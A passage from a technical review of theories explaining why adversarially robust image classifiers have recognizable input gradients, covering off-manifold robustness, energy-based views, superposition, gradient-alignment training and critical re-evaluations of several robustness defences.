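Srinivas and colleagues replace the tilt with two quantities that make sense for any differentiable classifier. At an image x on the data manifold, they split a random noise vector u into a part along the manifold and a part at right angles to it, u_off. They split the gradient in the same way. For a class score f, they define:

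- **Off-manifold robustness:** E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²] ≤ ρ₁
- **On-manifold gradient alignment:** ‖∇f − ∇_on f‖² / ‖∇f‖² ≤ ρ₂

The off-manifold ratio compares how much the output changes under off-manifold noise with how much it changes under all the noise. The alignment ratio is the share of the squared gradient that points off the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues prove that the two conditions are equivalent, with ρ₁ = ρ₂, as the noise shrinks to zero.

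The proof starts with very small noise u of strength σ, which changes the output by ∇f·u. The square of this change averages σ²‖∇f‖², or σ²‖∇_off f‖² if the noise is off-manifold. Dividing the off-manifold average by the first cancels σ² and leaves the alignment ratio. For the weights (1, 10), both ratios are 100/101.

The theorem is therefore close to a restatement. It connects how a network responds to noise with the direction of its gradient, but does not explain why training should produce either property. It also applies only to very small noise. A large step off a curved manifold can land on another part of the manifold, so extending the result to larger noise requires the manifold to be fairly flat. Srinivas and colleagues expect image manifolds to be smooth enough for this.

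They then ask where the gradient of the best possible classifier would point. If all classes are equally common, the Bayes-optimal classifier computes

p(y | x) = p(x | y) / Σⱼ p(x | j)

Suppose an image consists of an object s and a background d that carries no information about the class. Then p(x | y) = p(s | y) · p(d | s). The factor p(d | s) is the same for every class, so it cancels in p(y | x). Changing the background therefore doesn't change the prediction, and the gradient there is zero. Srinivas and colleagues call the informative part of the image the signal and the rest the distractor. Their second theorem places the gradients of a Bayes-optimal classifier on the "signal manifold".

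The formula behind this result is undefined away from the data manifold, where an image has probability zero under every class. Srinivas and colleagues therefore use a slightly noisy version of the data, which gives every image some probability. The cancellation also requires the background to add no information about the class once the object is known. Their definition requires only that the background be independent of the class, which is not enough. For example, if the class depended on whether two pixels matched, neither pixel alone would help predict it, but the best classifier would need both.

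Many datasets have no distractor in this sense. CIFAR-10 ships, for example, tend to appear on water, so the water helps identify the class and an ideal classifier may respond to it, even though people might not count water as a feature of a ship. Srinivas and colleagues therefore state the link to human perception as a hypothesis, which is that gradients are perceptually aligned if and only if they lie on the signal manifold.

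They tested part of this idea by adding the letter "A" to MNIST digits as a distractor. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the relative difference was much larger in an adversarially trained network. This supports the idea, but real backgrounds are rarely so easy to separate from the object.

### Why the penalty acts off the manifold first

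A gradient penalty treats every direction in pixel space alike, so it is not obvious why it should favour any of them. Srinivas and colleagues explain this by splitting the penalty. The on-manifold and off-manifold parts of the gradient are at right angles, so their squared lengths add up:

E[L + λ‖∇_on f‖²] + λ · E[‖∇_off f‖²]

The ordinary loss L depends only on the outputs at the training images, which lie on the manifold. Training can therefore reduce the off-manifold slope without raising the loss, but it can't remove the on-manifold slope, because the output has to change between classes. This predicts that the off-manifold response falls before the on-manifold response and accuracy do, which is the order measured on CIFAR-10.

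The split also suggests why the remaining gradient is recognizable. Once training has removed the off-manifold part, the directions that are left lead from one natural image towards others.

The argument is exact for linear models. Training with a penalty on the squared weights gives a weight vector that is a weighted sum of the training images. In the two-dimensional example, every such sum lies on the horizontal axis, so w₂ must be zero. The same weights affect both slopes in a deep network, and training may not be able to change one slope without changing the other. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof for networks.

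The split explains the loss of accuracy better than it explains the later decline in recognizability. In the two-dimensional example, strengthening the penalty further shrinks w₁, but the gradient still points exactly at the other class. The boundary stays at a distance of 1, and the classifier only becomes less confident.

Recognizability declines if some off-manifold slope always remains. For example, if the off-manifold slope stays at 0.05 while the on-manifold slope falls from 1 to 0.1, the off-manifold share of the squared gradient rises from 0.25% to 20%. Finite training and limited data make some leftover slope likely, but the theory does not predict its size or where recognizability should peak.

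### Alignment between the gradient and the image

Etmann and colleagues explain recognizable gradients by the alignment between the gradient and the image, which for a linear classifier with score w·x equals the distance to the boundary. Both are equal to

‖x‖ · |cos θ|

where θ is the angle between the image and the weights. The length of the image is fixed, so the only way to move the boundary farther away is to turn the weights towards the image or directly away from it. The gradient then looks more like the image or its negative.

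A constant term b in the score breaks the equality. The distance can then be up to |b|/‖w‖ larger than the alignment, or much smaller. Suppose a program stores the two-dimensional data with 1 added to every vertical value, so that the images are at (1, 1) and (−1, 1). With suitable constant terms, both classifiers make the same predictions as before, and the distances remain 0.0995 and 1. But the alignment at (1, 1) is now 11/√101 ≈ 1.09 for the fragile weights and 1 for the robust ones. The fragile classifier has the higher alignment only because the program encodes the pixels differently.

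Deep networks that use ReLU and have no constant terms share a useful property with linear models: doubling all the pixel values doubles every logit. Etmann and colleagues show that distance and alignment are again equal for such networks, with two changes. The distance comes from a linear approximation at the image, and the gradient is that of the difference between the predicted class's logit and the logit of the class with the nearest boundary. In a network with constant terms, each logit is x·∇ₓf plus a remainder. Writing g for the gradient of the logit difference and r for its remainder,

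approximate distance ≤ |x·g|/‖g‖ + |r|/‖g‖

They measured how much of this bound came from the alignment term. On ImageNet, the share rose from below 0.55 to almost 0.85 as the networks became more robust. Stronger regularisation therefore seems to have made these networks behave more like the linear model, as well as moving their boundaries farther away. On MNIST, the share fell as the remainder grew.

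Within a single network, images with higher alignment were farther from the decision boundary on MNIST but not on ImageNet. On ImageNet, the median of x·g/‖g‖, where g is now the gradient of the predicted class's logit, was close to zero. The gradient was therefore about as likely to point against the image as along it, and alignment rose because the values spread out in both directions. A negative of an image can still show an object's outline, but this is weaker support than a gradient that consistently reproduced the image would be.

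*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* takes the same idea to its limit. It treats the classifier near an image as linear and compares the true class y with another class c. If J_y and J_c are the gradients of their scores and b_y and b_c are the constant terms, the distance to the boundary is

[(J_y − J_c)·x + b_y − b_c] / ‖J_y − J_c‖

If the constant terms can contribute at most λ, the distance is greatest when J_y − J_c points along x, which gives ‖x‖ + λ. The most robust local model therefore has a gradient that copies the training image, including its background. A Bayes-optimal classifier's gradient would be zero over an uninformative background, so the two theories imply different ideal gradients.

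The difference may come from the amount of data. The copying result applies to sparse datasets, where a model can change its loss on one training image without affecting its loss on the others. In the paper's experiments, gradients on MNIST copied the images less as data augmentation (adding altered versions of the training images) increased. On CIFAR-10, the gradients of larger networks copied the images more than those of smaller networks did.

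### Classifiers as energy-based models

Another explanation treats the classifier as a hidden generative model. A network with logits fⱼ(x) computes its class scores with softmax:

p(y | x) = exp(f_y(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

Grathwohl and colleagues proposed in 2020 that the same logits can also define a probability for each combination of image and class:

p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Summing over the classes gives a probability density for images, p(x). The energy of an image is −log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)), so images with low energy are more probable. Since neither Z nor the overall frequency of a class depends on x,

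∇ₓ log p(x | y) = ∇ₓ f_y(x)

If the density defined by the logits resembled the density of real images, the gradient of the "ship" logit would point towards more typical pictures of ships. Following it for many steps would produce a picture of a ship. Srinivas and colleagues credit two earlier papers with suggesting this link between a classifier's gradients and the density of the data. They cite the link as a theoretical basis for comparing gradients with a diffusion model's score.

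Ordinary training does not make this density accurate, because adding the same function of x to every logit changes the density but not the class probabilities or the loss. In the two-dimensional example, if the two logits are plus and minus half the score, adding −50x₂² to both concentrates the density near the horizontal axis without changing any prediction. The energy-based account therefore needs a further reason why robust training should produce a realistic density when many densities fit the same predictions.

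The account also applies to some gradients better than others. The gradient that reduces the loss for class y is

∇ₓ log p(y | x) = ∇ₓ log p(x | y) − ∇ₓ log p(x)

A term added equally to all the logits cancels in the loss. The loss gradients that Tsipras and colleagues displayed therefore depend on differences between the class logits, and cannot be used to tell whether the network has a realistic probability density over images in general.

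Srinivas and colleagues found that robust gradients are similar to a diffusion model's score, which fits the energy-based account. The similarity fits the off-manifold account equally well, because they chose the score as a substitute for the Bayes-optimal gradient, reasoning that both lie along the same manifold.

### Predictive features that people cannot see

The accounts based on tilting and off-manifold slope treat much of a network's sensitivity to noise as useless. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that it carries real information about the class. They use "non-robust features" for patterns that predict the class well in real images but that small perturbations can reverse. In their view, people can't make sense of them.

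The main evidence comes from an experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues perturbed images towards another class and labelled them with that class, so that an image that looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these images could still classify ordinary photographs, so the perturbations must have contained something that also distinguishes real cats. They also built a dataset meant to contain only robust features, and ordinary training on it produced a network with some robustness.

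A small change to the two-dimensional example shows how this differs from useless tilt. If the images of class A are at (1, 0.1) and those of class B are at (−1, −0.1), the vertical value also predicts the class, though it is small. At the A image, the weights (1, 10) give a score of 2 and the weights (1, 0) give a score of 1, so ordinary training favors (1, 10). Those weights are fragile because a vertical change of 0.2 turns A's vertical value into B's, while the same change to the horizontal value hardly matters. A robust classifier therefore has to give up most of the extra evidence from the vertical value.

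One explanation for recognizable gradients is that robust training discards the patterns that small perturbations can reverse. People also rely on features that survive small changes, so the features the model keeps should overlap with theirs. This overlap is plausible but unproven, since a pattern can survive a perturbation of 8/255 and still mean nothing to a person.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes how useful non-robust features are. If they were as useful as ordinary image features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. Predicting labels for one dataset is a weaker test, because a pattern can help with that task but be useless for others.

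Another objection is that some perturbations may not use such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one set of weights. In the original two-dimensional example, the vertical value is always zero, so a weight of 10 on it is a bug, but when the vertical value is ±0.1, the same weight responds to a feature. A real network can have both kinds of sensitivity, and either could make its gradient look like noise.

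### Superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause of adversarial examples in how a network stores features. They treat a feature as a direction in the space of the network's internal values. A layer with 20 values has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. If most features are absent from most images, the layer can store many more than 20 features by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

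Overlapping features interfere with one another, but the interference is small in an ordinary image because only a few features are active. An attacker can activate many at once. If 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, and the attacker raises each by 0.1, the target rises by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. Such a perturbation would look like noise because it combines faint traces of many unrelated features.

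Gorton and Lewis tested this on a toy model that compresses 100 features into 20 internal values and then reconstructs them. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature appeared. More superposition generally made the model more vulnerable, except for a dip in vulnerability where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Training the same models on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs reduced superposition. In one comparison, the ordinary model had about twice the average interference of the robust one.

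Gorton and Lewis couldn't measure superposition directly in a real network, so they used sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a network's internal values from a small number of active features. In ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5, the reconstructions became more accurate as the budget increased. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they can think of no other explanation. Another possible explanation is that the internal values of robust networks vary in fewer directions, which could make them easier to reconstruct even if the features overlapped just as much.

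They also found that clean images activated an average of 126 features in the last stage of the network, compared with 128 under FGSM and 351 under PGD. The PGD result fits an attack that exploits interference between many features. The FGSM result does not, although FGSM is a weaker attack.

Gorton and Lewis have causal evidence that superposition and robustness affect each other only in the toy model. In real networks, they changed robustness and measured a proxy for superposition, but could not change superposition and measure the effect on robustness. Their account also gives a more direct explanation for why individual neurons might be easier to interpret than for why an input gradient should look like an object. The toy model's inputs are lists of feature values, so it cannot be used to test whether people would recognize its gradients.

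### How much of image space a class occupies

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examine the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with at least 90% confidence. They propose that in a fragile network, this set spreads through so many dimensions that every image lies close to it. A small perturbation can then move a picture of a dog into the "cat" set without making it look like a cat.

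To sample a region, they start from random noise, follow the gradient that raises the class probability, and stop when the confidence passes 90%. They measure how many directions the samples spread over with the participation ratio:

(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Each λᵢ is the variance of the samples along one principal direction. The ratio is 1 if the samples vary along a single line and 3,072 if they vary equally in every direction of CIFAR-10's pixel space.

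The ratio was about 3,060 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy, and about 10 for real images of a single class. Across 18 networks, the ratio fell as robust accuracy at 8/255 rose, but it still averaged about 250 for the most robust networks.

They explain the effect on distance with a simplified region, a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a D-dimensional space of pixel values between 0 and 1. The average squared distance from a random image to it is approximately

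(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the typical radius of the ellipsoid. Each direction that the ellipsoid does not fill contributes 1/6, the average squared difference between two random pixel values. For 3,072 pixel values, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one that fills every dimension. The real networks showed the same trend, with higher-dimensional regions lying closer to random noise.

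Recognizable samples appeared only in the lowest-dimensional regions of the most robust networks:

| Network's robust accuracy | Recognizable samples | Participation ratio of those classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | — |
| 43.21% | None (ratios from 1,397 to 3,016) | — |
| 60.04% | Dog, horse | 307, 289 |
| 71.07% | Horse, dog, deer | 140, 133, 80 |

The way Salvatore and colleagues sample the regions probably explains part of this pattern. A fragile network reaches 90% confidence after a tiny change, so each sample is almost the same as the random noise it started from, which varies in every direction. The high participation ratio then mostly reflects how close the region is to the starting points, so it is hard to treat dimension as a separate cause of that closeness.

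The stopping rule may also affect what the samples look like. Helland and VanHoudnos obtained recognizable objects by running their attacks from noise for many steps, whereas Salvatore and colleagues stopped as soon as a network became confident. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident on test images they classify correctly, so a search that reaches 90% has gone past the confidence they have on most real images.

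High confidence in noise does not directly contradict the energy-based account. Confidence depends only on how the classes compare for a single image, so a network can classify a patch of noise as a cat rather than a dog with high confidence while assigning that patch a very low density relative to other images.

### What the accounts predict and where they disagree

The accounts make different predictions about training strength, and each depends on at least one step that nobody has established for real networks:

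| Account | As training becomes stronger | When training is excessive | Main unproven step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary tilting | Useless tilt disappears at no cost, then useful tilt at some cost | The gradient becomes a difference between average images | Adversarial training removes tilt in deep networks |
| Off-manifold robustness | The off-manifold slope falls first | The on-manifold slope and accuracy fall | Training can change the two slopes separately |
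| Alignment with the image | The gradient looks more like the image or its negative | Alignment can level off if constant terms grow | This alignment is what people recognize |
| Energy-based model | Logit gradients become closer to those of the real density | No clear prediction | Robust training selects a realistic density |
| Non-robust features | Useful but fragile patterns disappear, which costs accuracy | Only features that survive large perturbations remain | People recognize the surviving features |
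| Superposition | Features overlap less | The network stores fewer features | Overlap causes fragility in real networks |
| Dimension of class regions | Each region spreads over fewer directions | No prediction once the network stops separating classes | High dimension is a cause of fragility |

Only the off-manifold account separates a harmless stage from a harmful one in a way that matches the measured rise and fall of gradient alignment. Boundary tilting has a similar harmless stage, but its prediction for excessive regularisation does not fit Helland and VanHoudnos's constant classifier, whose gradient was unrelated to the classes. That prediction comes from linear support vector machines, and deep networks may collapse differently.

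The main disagreement is about whether the sensitivity that robust training removes was useful. Removing it should leave accuracy unchanged if it was purely off-manifold, but should lower accuracy from the start if it was a response to non-robust features. Superposition also implies an early drop in accuracy, because a network that stores fewer features can represent less.

The measurements cannot fully settle this, because Srinivas and colleagues estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, which tends to discard faint patterns. A faint pattern that predicts the class could therefore count as off-manifold. Their results show that sensitivity outside the main visible directions falls first, but some of that sensitivity may have been useful.

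Penalising only the off-manifold slope would be a more direct test. If gradients became recognizable and accuracy stayed the same, most of the noise in ordinary gradients would have been off-manifold slope that did not help classification. If accuracy fell, the penalised directions must have contained real features. The experiment would need several estimates of the manifold, with more and fewer directions, to check that the result did not depend on which directions the autoencoder classed as off-manifold.

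## Whether recognizable gradients imply robustness or explain a decision

The accounts above explain why a robust network has recognizable gradients. In the other direction, training a network directly for recognizable gradients helps make it robust, but researchers cannot reliably judge a network's robustness by looking at its perturbations.

### Training for aligned gradients

Ganz and colleagues trained networks to have aligned gradients without showing them any attacked images. They minimise

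L(θ, x, y) + λ · Σₜ [1 − cos(∇ₓfₜ(x), g(x, t))]

Here fₜ is the logit of class t, g(x, t) is a target for its gradient, and the cosine is 1 when the gradient and target point in the same direction. The sum runs over all classes, and λ sets the weight of the added term. Unlike a gradient penalty, this term doesn't depend on the gradient's length.

The gradient's direction alone can be enough to make a classifier robust, as the two-pixel example shows. Suppose the target direction points from the A image at (1, 0) to the B image at (−1, 0). Its cosine with the gradient of B's logit is 1/√101 ≈ 0.0995 for the weights (1, 10) and 1 for the weights (1, 0). For both sets of weights, this cosine equals the distance from the A image to the decision boundary, so in this case aligning the gradient with the target is the same as making the classifier robust.

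Nobody knows the correct target gradient for a real photograph, so Ganz and colleagues tried four. Three point from the image x towards a representative r of the target class, so that g = r − x. The representative was an arbitrary training image from the class, the average of the class's training images, or the image most similar to x in a sample of the class. The fourth target is ∇ₓ log p(x | t) − ∇ₓ log p(x), which equals ∇ₓ log p(t | x), as in the energy-based account. A diffusion model that takes the class into account estimates the first term, and one that ignores the class estimates the second. Both models work on noisy images. With too much noise the target has little to do with the photograph, and with too little the two terms almost cancel, so Ganz and colleagues used a medium level.

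They confirmed by eye that large-budget perturbations against the trained networks showed the target class. They then ran AutoAttack on ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Aligned with one image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Aligned with class averages | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
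| Aligned with nearest images | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| Aligned with diffusion models | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

Every target made the network substantially more robust, even a single arbitrary picture for each class. Ganz and colleagues call the diffusion result comparable to adversarial training, which is fair for the ℓ2 budget, but at 8/255 the network was almost 14 points behind the one trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Its clean accuracy was also lower than that of either adversarially trained network.

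Alignment outperformed adversarial training in settings where adversarial training does poorly. On STL, which has only 5,000 labelled training images, alignment to the diffusion target gave 74.8% clean accuracy and 66.0% robust accuracy at the ℓ2 budget, compared with about 55% and 46% for adversarial training. Alignment to class averages also beat adversarial training on STL, so the advantage did not depend entirely on what the diffusion models had learned. With a vision transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, alignment gave 61.0% robust accuracy at the ℓ2 budget, compared with about 43% for adversarial training.

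Alignment can also improve the results of adversarial training. Combining alignment with TRADES raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from 43.5% to 45.8%, and clean accuracy from 83.0% to 84.6%. When Ganz and colleagues increased λ, the perturbations became more recognizable and the models more robust.

Gradient masking probably does not explain these results, because the networks are standard and have no random steps, and AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients.

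### Whether the target has to be meaningful

A consistent target might make a network robust even if it looked like nothing at all. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019) had tested this possibility in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*. Their method rewards alignment for the correct class only, and also penalises the gradient's length:

L(θ, x, y) − λ_d · cos(∇ₓf_y, I(x)) + λ_m · ‖∇ₓf_y‖₂

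The target map I(x) came from a network that had already had adversarial training. They computed it with SmoothGrad and set values close to the map's average to zero. For comparison, they used maps from an ordinary network and scrambled versions of the robust network's maps. They also trained a network with a penalty on the gradients of all the logits but no target. These are the results for CIFAR-10:

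| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, 4/255 | Accuracy under PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust network's maps | 85.69% | 46.64% | 14.25% |
| The same maps, scrambled | 85.70% | 29.19% | 1.87% |
| Ordinary network's maps | 84.39% | 28.00% | 1.84% |
| Penalty without a target | 85.41% | 32.27% | 2.51% |
| Adversarial training (source of the robust maps) | 90.34% | 59.43% | 25.37% |

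The pattern in the map matters, because scrambling moves the values around without changing them. Gradient length does not explain the difference either. On MNIST, scrambling a larger share of the pixels made the gradients shorter, which should have improved accuracy under attack, but accuracy fell.

However, the ordinary network's maps were no better than scrambled ones. The benefit therefore depended on information from a network that was already robust, and the new network was less accurate and less robust than the one it learned from. Noack and colleagues say that for this reason they don't intend the method as a practical defence. Ganz and colleagues provide stronger evidence that alignment can produce robustness, because none of their targets came from a robust classifier.

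The attack was also weaker than AutoAttack. Noack and colleagues ran 40-step PGD from three random starting points and averaged the accuracies. The reported accuracy would have been lower if they had counted an image as misclassified when any of the runs succeeded.

The evaluation matters even more for *DeepDefense*, in which Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2025) train the loss gradient at each of a network's first three layers to point in the same direction as that layer's values. They reason that if the gradient is parallel to the input, a perturbation at right angles to the input has no first-order effect on the loss. But an attacker can choose other directions, or perturbations large enough that the first-order approximation fails.

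On CIFAR-10, their network was 74.6% accurate under PGD, compared with 24.6% for an adversarially trained one. Under a targeted attack with automatically adjusted step sizes, their network was 19.4% accurate and the adversarially trained one 28.0%. A drop of 55 points from one gradient attack to another is a strong sign of gradient masking.

Their AutoAttack results cannot be right. AutoAttack includes the targeted attack, so under the same settings it should reduce accuracy at least as much. Yet they report that an undefended network was 86.3% accurate under AutoAttack and 0% accurate under the targeted attack alone. The comparison also omits the perturbation budgets, so it is unclear how the 19.4% relates to other published figures.

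The alignment carried over poorly to new images, with an average cosine of about 0.94 on training images but only 0.52 to 0.54 on test images. In one example, the perturbation needed to fool the network was shaped like a horse, apparently the one already in the photograph. A gradient that copies the image can therefore produce a perturbation that people recognize but that doesn't show the attack's target class.

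### Recognizable perturbations without much robustness

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed a defence without adversarial training and presented its recognizable perturbations as a sign of robustness. Their "Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis" is that a model will be robust if attacks on it usually look meaningful to people. The defence classifies an image in three steps:

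1. It makes copies of the image at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, adds random noise, shifts and colour changes, enlarges the copies to the same size and gives them all to the network together.
2. It makes a separate prediction from each of many layers, because an attack that fools the last layer often leaves the predictions of earlier layers unchanged.
3. It combines the predictions with a rule called CrossMax. This subtracts each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits, then subtracts each class's highest remaining value across the layers, and takes the third-highest value for each class. A single very confident layer then can't decide the result.

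A combination of three such networks reached 71.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, and 48.2% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The best entries on a public leaderboard scored 73.7% and 42.7%. Adding light adversarial training raised the combination's results to 78.1% and 51.3%. The CIFAR-10 figures come from only 128 test images, so sampling error alone is about four points.

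Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested the defence again in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. They found that its randomness made the loss surface very spiky, and that CrossMax also obstructed gradient attacks. Their attack therefore optimised perturbations against a copy of the network that used a plain average instead of CrossMax, then applied them to the full defence. It also averaged each gradient over many random versions of the input. Each row below adds to the attack in the row before it, starting from PGD:

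| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Perturbations made without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging, tuned steps and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Combining this with a second attack lowered the figures to 10.9% and 13.6%. These results come from 100 test images per dataset, but the drop from AutoAttack's figures is far too large to be sampling error.

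The first version of the re-evaluation reported robustness near zero because of a bug, which Fort (2025) explained in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the budget from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error, and the figures in the table come from their corrected version.

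Fort also reported a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence, and argued that some successful attacks had changed what people saw in the images. Zhang and colleagues had trained single networks with the released code, because the code and weights for the strongest combination were not public. Their results therefore do not directly measure the robustness of the network that scored 71.9%, but they show that most of the robustness measured with AutoAttack in the released defence was not real.

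The shape of the loss surface explains how the perturbations could still be recognizable. When Zhang and colleagues averaged out the randomness, the surface had a fairly smooth overall slope with small spikes on top. An attack with no size limit can follow the overall slope far enough to produce a picture of a cat, while a standard attack limited to 8/255 gets stuck among the spikes. An attack that succeeds with large perturbations is therefore weaker evidence against gradient masking than it seems.

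Using several resolutions may also be enough to make perturbations recognizable. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that even attacks on ordinary pretrained classifiers gave recognizable images when the perturbation was a sum of patterns at different resolutions. At the lowest resolution, one value controls a block of 8 by 8 pixels, so its gradient is the sum of 64 pixel gradients. Suppose each pixel gradient has a consistent part of 0.1 and a random part of +1 or −1. The consistent parts add up to 6.4, while the random parts typically add up to about +8 or −8. The consistent part grows from a tenth of the size of the random part to four fifths of it, without any change to the classifier. Comparing how recognizable two networks' perturbations are is therefore fair only if the attacks build them in the same way.

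Zhang and colleagues point to an earlier defence, ME-Net, that had interpretable gradients but little robustness under attacks designed against it. The networks that Aggarwal and colleagues trained with very small adversarial budgets are a milder case of the same mismatch. Ganz and colleagues showed that training for alignment can make a network more robust, but a network can get recognizable perturbations in other ways.

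### Why a recognizable gradient may not be an explanation

Many researchers explain a prediction by displaying the gradient of a class's logit as a map of the pixels that mattered. Srinivas and Fleuret pointed out in 2021 that this gradient can be changed arbitrarily without changing any prediction, because adding the same function of the image to every logit does not affect the class probabilities. A classifier's energy-based density is undetermined for the same reason.

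In the two-pixel example, the robust classifier can have the logits x₁/2 for A and −x₁/2 for B. Adding 5x₂ to both changes the gradient of A's logit from (0.5, 0) to (0.5, 5), so 99% of its squared length now points off the data. The predictions and the distance to the boundary stay the same. In a real network, the added function could have a gradient that looks like a ship at every image. People would then see a ship in the maps for both "dog" and "ship".

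This objection applies only to the gradients of single logits. The loss gradient, the gradient of a class probability, and the difference between two logit gradients are safer for explaining why a network preferred one class to another.

It also reveals a possible shortcut in the alignment training of Ganz and colleagues. Their targets of the form r − x contain −x for every class. A network could therefore improve its alignment by subtracting ½‖x‖² from every logit, which adds −x to each logit's gradient without changing the network's predictions or robustness. The networks did become robust, so they cannot have relied on this shortcut alone, but a high cosine is not by itself evidence that the classifier's decisions have changed.

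Some methods that modify the gradient to get a clearer map have a different problem. Guided backpropagation, for example, computes the gradient layer by layer from the output back to the image and discards negative values at each ReLU. Nie, Zhang and Patel argued in 2018 that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image regardless of the network's decision, so the map of a dog photograph shows a clear dog whatever class the network predicts. They attributed the effect to discarding negative values and to each convolutional filter covering only a small patch of the image.

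Noack and colleagues cite two tests from earlier research for detecting such methods. A map should change when the network's weights or training labels change, and it should stay the same when adding a constant to every input does not change the network's decisions. They report that several popular methods, including guided backpropagation, do not meet these requirements. SmoothGrad does, which is one reason they chose it for their target maps.

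The input gradients of robust networks may still be informative despite these two problems, and there is evidence that they pick out the right regions. In 2021, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli used pixel-removal tests on several datasets to check whether the pixels with the largest gradients carry more information about the class than those with the smallest. This was true for adversarially trained networks but often not for ordinary ones.

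They also built a dataset in which the informative region of each image is known in advance. Each image has two blocks, one containing a handwritten digit and the other a pattern that is the same for every class, and the digit's position varies at random. The gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, even though only the digit could help with classification. The gradients of adversarially trained networks mostly highlighted the digit. Because both blocks contain clear shapes, the test can distinguish gradients that highlight the informative region from gradients that trace any shape in the image.

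Finding the informative region only partly explains a decision. The gradient can show that a bird's beak matters to the prediction, but not how the network combines the beak with the wings, or whether it would recognize the bird without either. A clear gradient from a robust network also cannot explain the decisions of an ordinary network, which may depend on patterns that the robust one does not use.

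### Counterfactual images and image generators

Some current methods need meaningful gradients or features but do not need a network that can withstand a determined attacker. One use is making counterfactual images, which show how a picture would have to change for a classifier to give another answer. The usual objective is

min over x of r(x*, x) + λ · L(θ, x, t)

where x* is the original image, t is the desired class and r measures the distance between the images. A targeted adversarial attack has almost the same objective, so the choice of distance largely determines whether the result is an explanation or an imperceptible trick.

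Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, take the distance from the internal values of a robust network. They use it to explain ordinary classifiers. An image generator G turns short lists of numbers z into pictures, and the method looks for a path z₀, z₁, …, z_T from the original image to one of the desired class. Apart from a constant factor, the cost of the path is

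Σᵢ Σₖ wₖ ‖hₖ(G(zᵢ₊₁)) − hₖ(G(zᵢ))‖²

Here hₖ(·) is the list of values in layer k of the robust network, and wₖ corrects for the layer's size. The method first fixes both ends of the path and smooths the points between them. It then lets the far end move, gradually increases the weight on the ordinary classifier's loss, and repeatedly shortens the path to the nearest point that already has the desired class. Zaher and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on three image datasets.

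This distance has a drawback for explanation. It penalises changes that the robust network registers as large but people would barely notice, and it favours smooth, visible ones. If the ordinary classifier relies on a faint pattern, the counterfactual image will tend to show a visible change instead. That change would also alter the classifier's answer, but the image may hide the classifier's main weakness.

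Image generation is another use. A flow model turns random noise into a picture in many small steps, and errors build up along the way. In *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching*, Bojan, Bojan Sellam and colleagues (2026) ran a trained flow model backwards from real images to find the intermediate states that lead to good pictures. They then trained a classifier to tell these states from those in ordinary generation. During generation, they used the classifier's gradient to move each intermediate state towards the states that lead to good pictures.

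Without adversarial training, the classifier's gradients were unstable and extra corrections did not consistently help. On CIFAR-10, one correction improved the Fréchet Inception Distance from 4.34 to 3.57, and five improved it to 3.47. A network trained to estimate the score directly reached 3.45 with one correction, and each of its corrections took half as many network evaluations as the classifier's. Bojan and colleagues used only the score network in their larger ImageNet experiment.

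The multi-resolution method of Fort and Lakshminarayanan also remains useful for making images. They used it to generate and edit pictures with CLIP, a network that matches images to text, by changing an image so that CLIP matched it more closely to a written description. Zhang and colleagues, who showed that the method provides little robustness as a defence, single out image generation and visualisation as a worthwhile use of the same idea.

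## What people see, and when a perturbation changes the true class

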